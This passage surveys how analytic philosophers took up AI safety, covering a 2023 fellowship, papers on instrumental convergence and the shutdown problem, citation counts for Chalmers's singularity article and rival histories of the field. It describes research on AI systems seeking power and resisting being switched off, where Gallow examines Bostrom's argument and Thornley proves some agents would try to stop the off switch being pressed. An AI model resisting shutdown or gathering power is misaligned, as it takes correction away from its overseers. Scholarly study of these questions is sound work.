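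The fellows were mostly known for work in other areas, such as epistemology, decision theory and the philosophy of language. Some of their work appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, one of the main general journals in analytic philosophy, which ran a special issue on AI safety. The issue's editors included Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who had been a fellow, and Dan Hendrycks, who directed the centre.

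In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's argument that almost any final goal gives a superintelligent machine a reason to gain power and protect itself. He found that an agent whose desires are chosen at random would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance and keep more options open. He thought this supported only a modest version of Bostrom's claim and fell far short of showing that most superintelligent machines would seek to dominate people.

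Elliott Thornley worked on the problem of building an agent that will let people switch it off. The problem came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute), and Thornley applied the methods of academic decision theory to it. He proved that agents meeting some plausible-looking conditions will often try to keep the off switch from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when this hinders their other aims.

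The fellowship money largely explains why many of the fellows took up the subject when they did. It is less clear that the money determined their conclusions, since Gallow's paper weakens an argument that the fellowship's sponsors took seriously. The funders did influence which questions a group of capable philosophers worked on in 2023, and therefore which papers journals received the following year.

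David Thorstad is a stronger example of a philosopher who disagreed with his funders. After a doctorate at Harvard, he took a research post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good with limited resources. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy and other donors associated with effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. He first circulated his argument against the singularity hypothesis as an institute working paper in 2022.

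Thorstad encountered effective altruists' claims about existential risk in detail because he worked among people who held them. Without that job he might never have written about the singularity, but it is clear from the paper that he did not share his colleagues' views. He later moved to Vanderbilt University and continued to criticise the claims on his blog.

### How far the subject has reached philosophy journals

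Citations are a rough measure of the effect of Chalmers's article. The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations of the article, and PhilArchive, an archive for philosophers, lists 70 of its 2016 reprint. The two databases cover different publications and may count different versions, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give the share of readers who are philosophers. Still, the figures suggest that many of his readers work outside philosophy.

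Of the four papers that PhilArchive lists first, only Thorstad's examines the argument for an intelligence explosion. Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defense of Fanaticism", published in 2022 in *Ethics*, one of the most selective journals in moral philosophy, is about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain modest one. Christian List's paper in *Philosophy and Technology* compares artificial intelligence with groups that act as agents, such as companies. Brett Karlan and Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, wrote about practical wisdom in learning machines.

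This pattern probably holds more widely. By 2026 the general analytic journals had published work on whether AI threatens humanity, including Müller and Cannon's paper on orthogonality in *Ratio* and the special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. In much of this work, philosophers assume very capable machines and examine what they would do. Fewer philosophers have worked on whether intelligence would grow explosively, the subject of the first half of Chalmers's article, and economists have done more to make that question precise.

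According to the abstract on the university's portal, the article encouraged philosophers of mind to take transhumanism, uploading and the singularity more seriously. That is probably true of uploading, on which philosophers have published a steady series of papers. It is harder to show for the singularity, because many of the philosophers who wrote about superintelligence after 2014 were answering Bostrom, and the success of language models gave those who wrote after 2022 another reason to take up the subject.

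### Rival histories of AI safety

Writers explaining the origins of concern about AI give philosophers very different roles. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, places this concern in a long tradition in his 2020 book *X-Risk*. He argues that people could worry about human extinction only after Enlightenment thinkers stopped assuming that the universe would preserve or replace whatever is valuable. On this account, philosophers such as Kant helped make the worry possible two centuries before the first computer, and Bostrom is a recent contributor.

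Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres give a much shorter and more hostile account in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They trace the pursuit of human-level AI, and much of the concern about its safety, to overlapping ideologies including transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. They connect these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. Philosophers are also central in their account, but as founders and promoters of a movement with wealthy backers.

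Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, writing in the same journal that year, described how donors, online forums, prizes, workshops and fellowships turned AI safety into a community with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

All of these writers were close to their subject in some way. Moynihan had worked with Bostrom's institute, and Torres had belonged to the movement before turning against it. Moynihan's account explains why the question makes sense to people, but not why a dozen philosophers took it up in San Francisco in 2023. Ahmed and colleagues explain that easily. Gebru and Torres are right that the early groups overlapped, and the careers of Bostrom, More and Pearce support them. But their account fits less well with Hofstadter, who organised his symposia because Kurzweil's predictions disturbed him, or with Searle, who thought the predictions confused.
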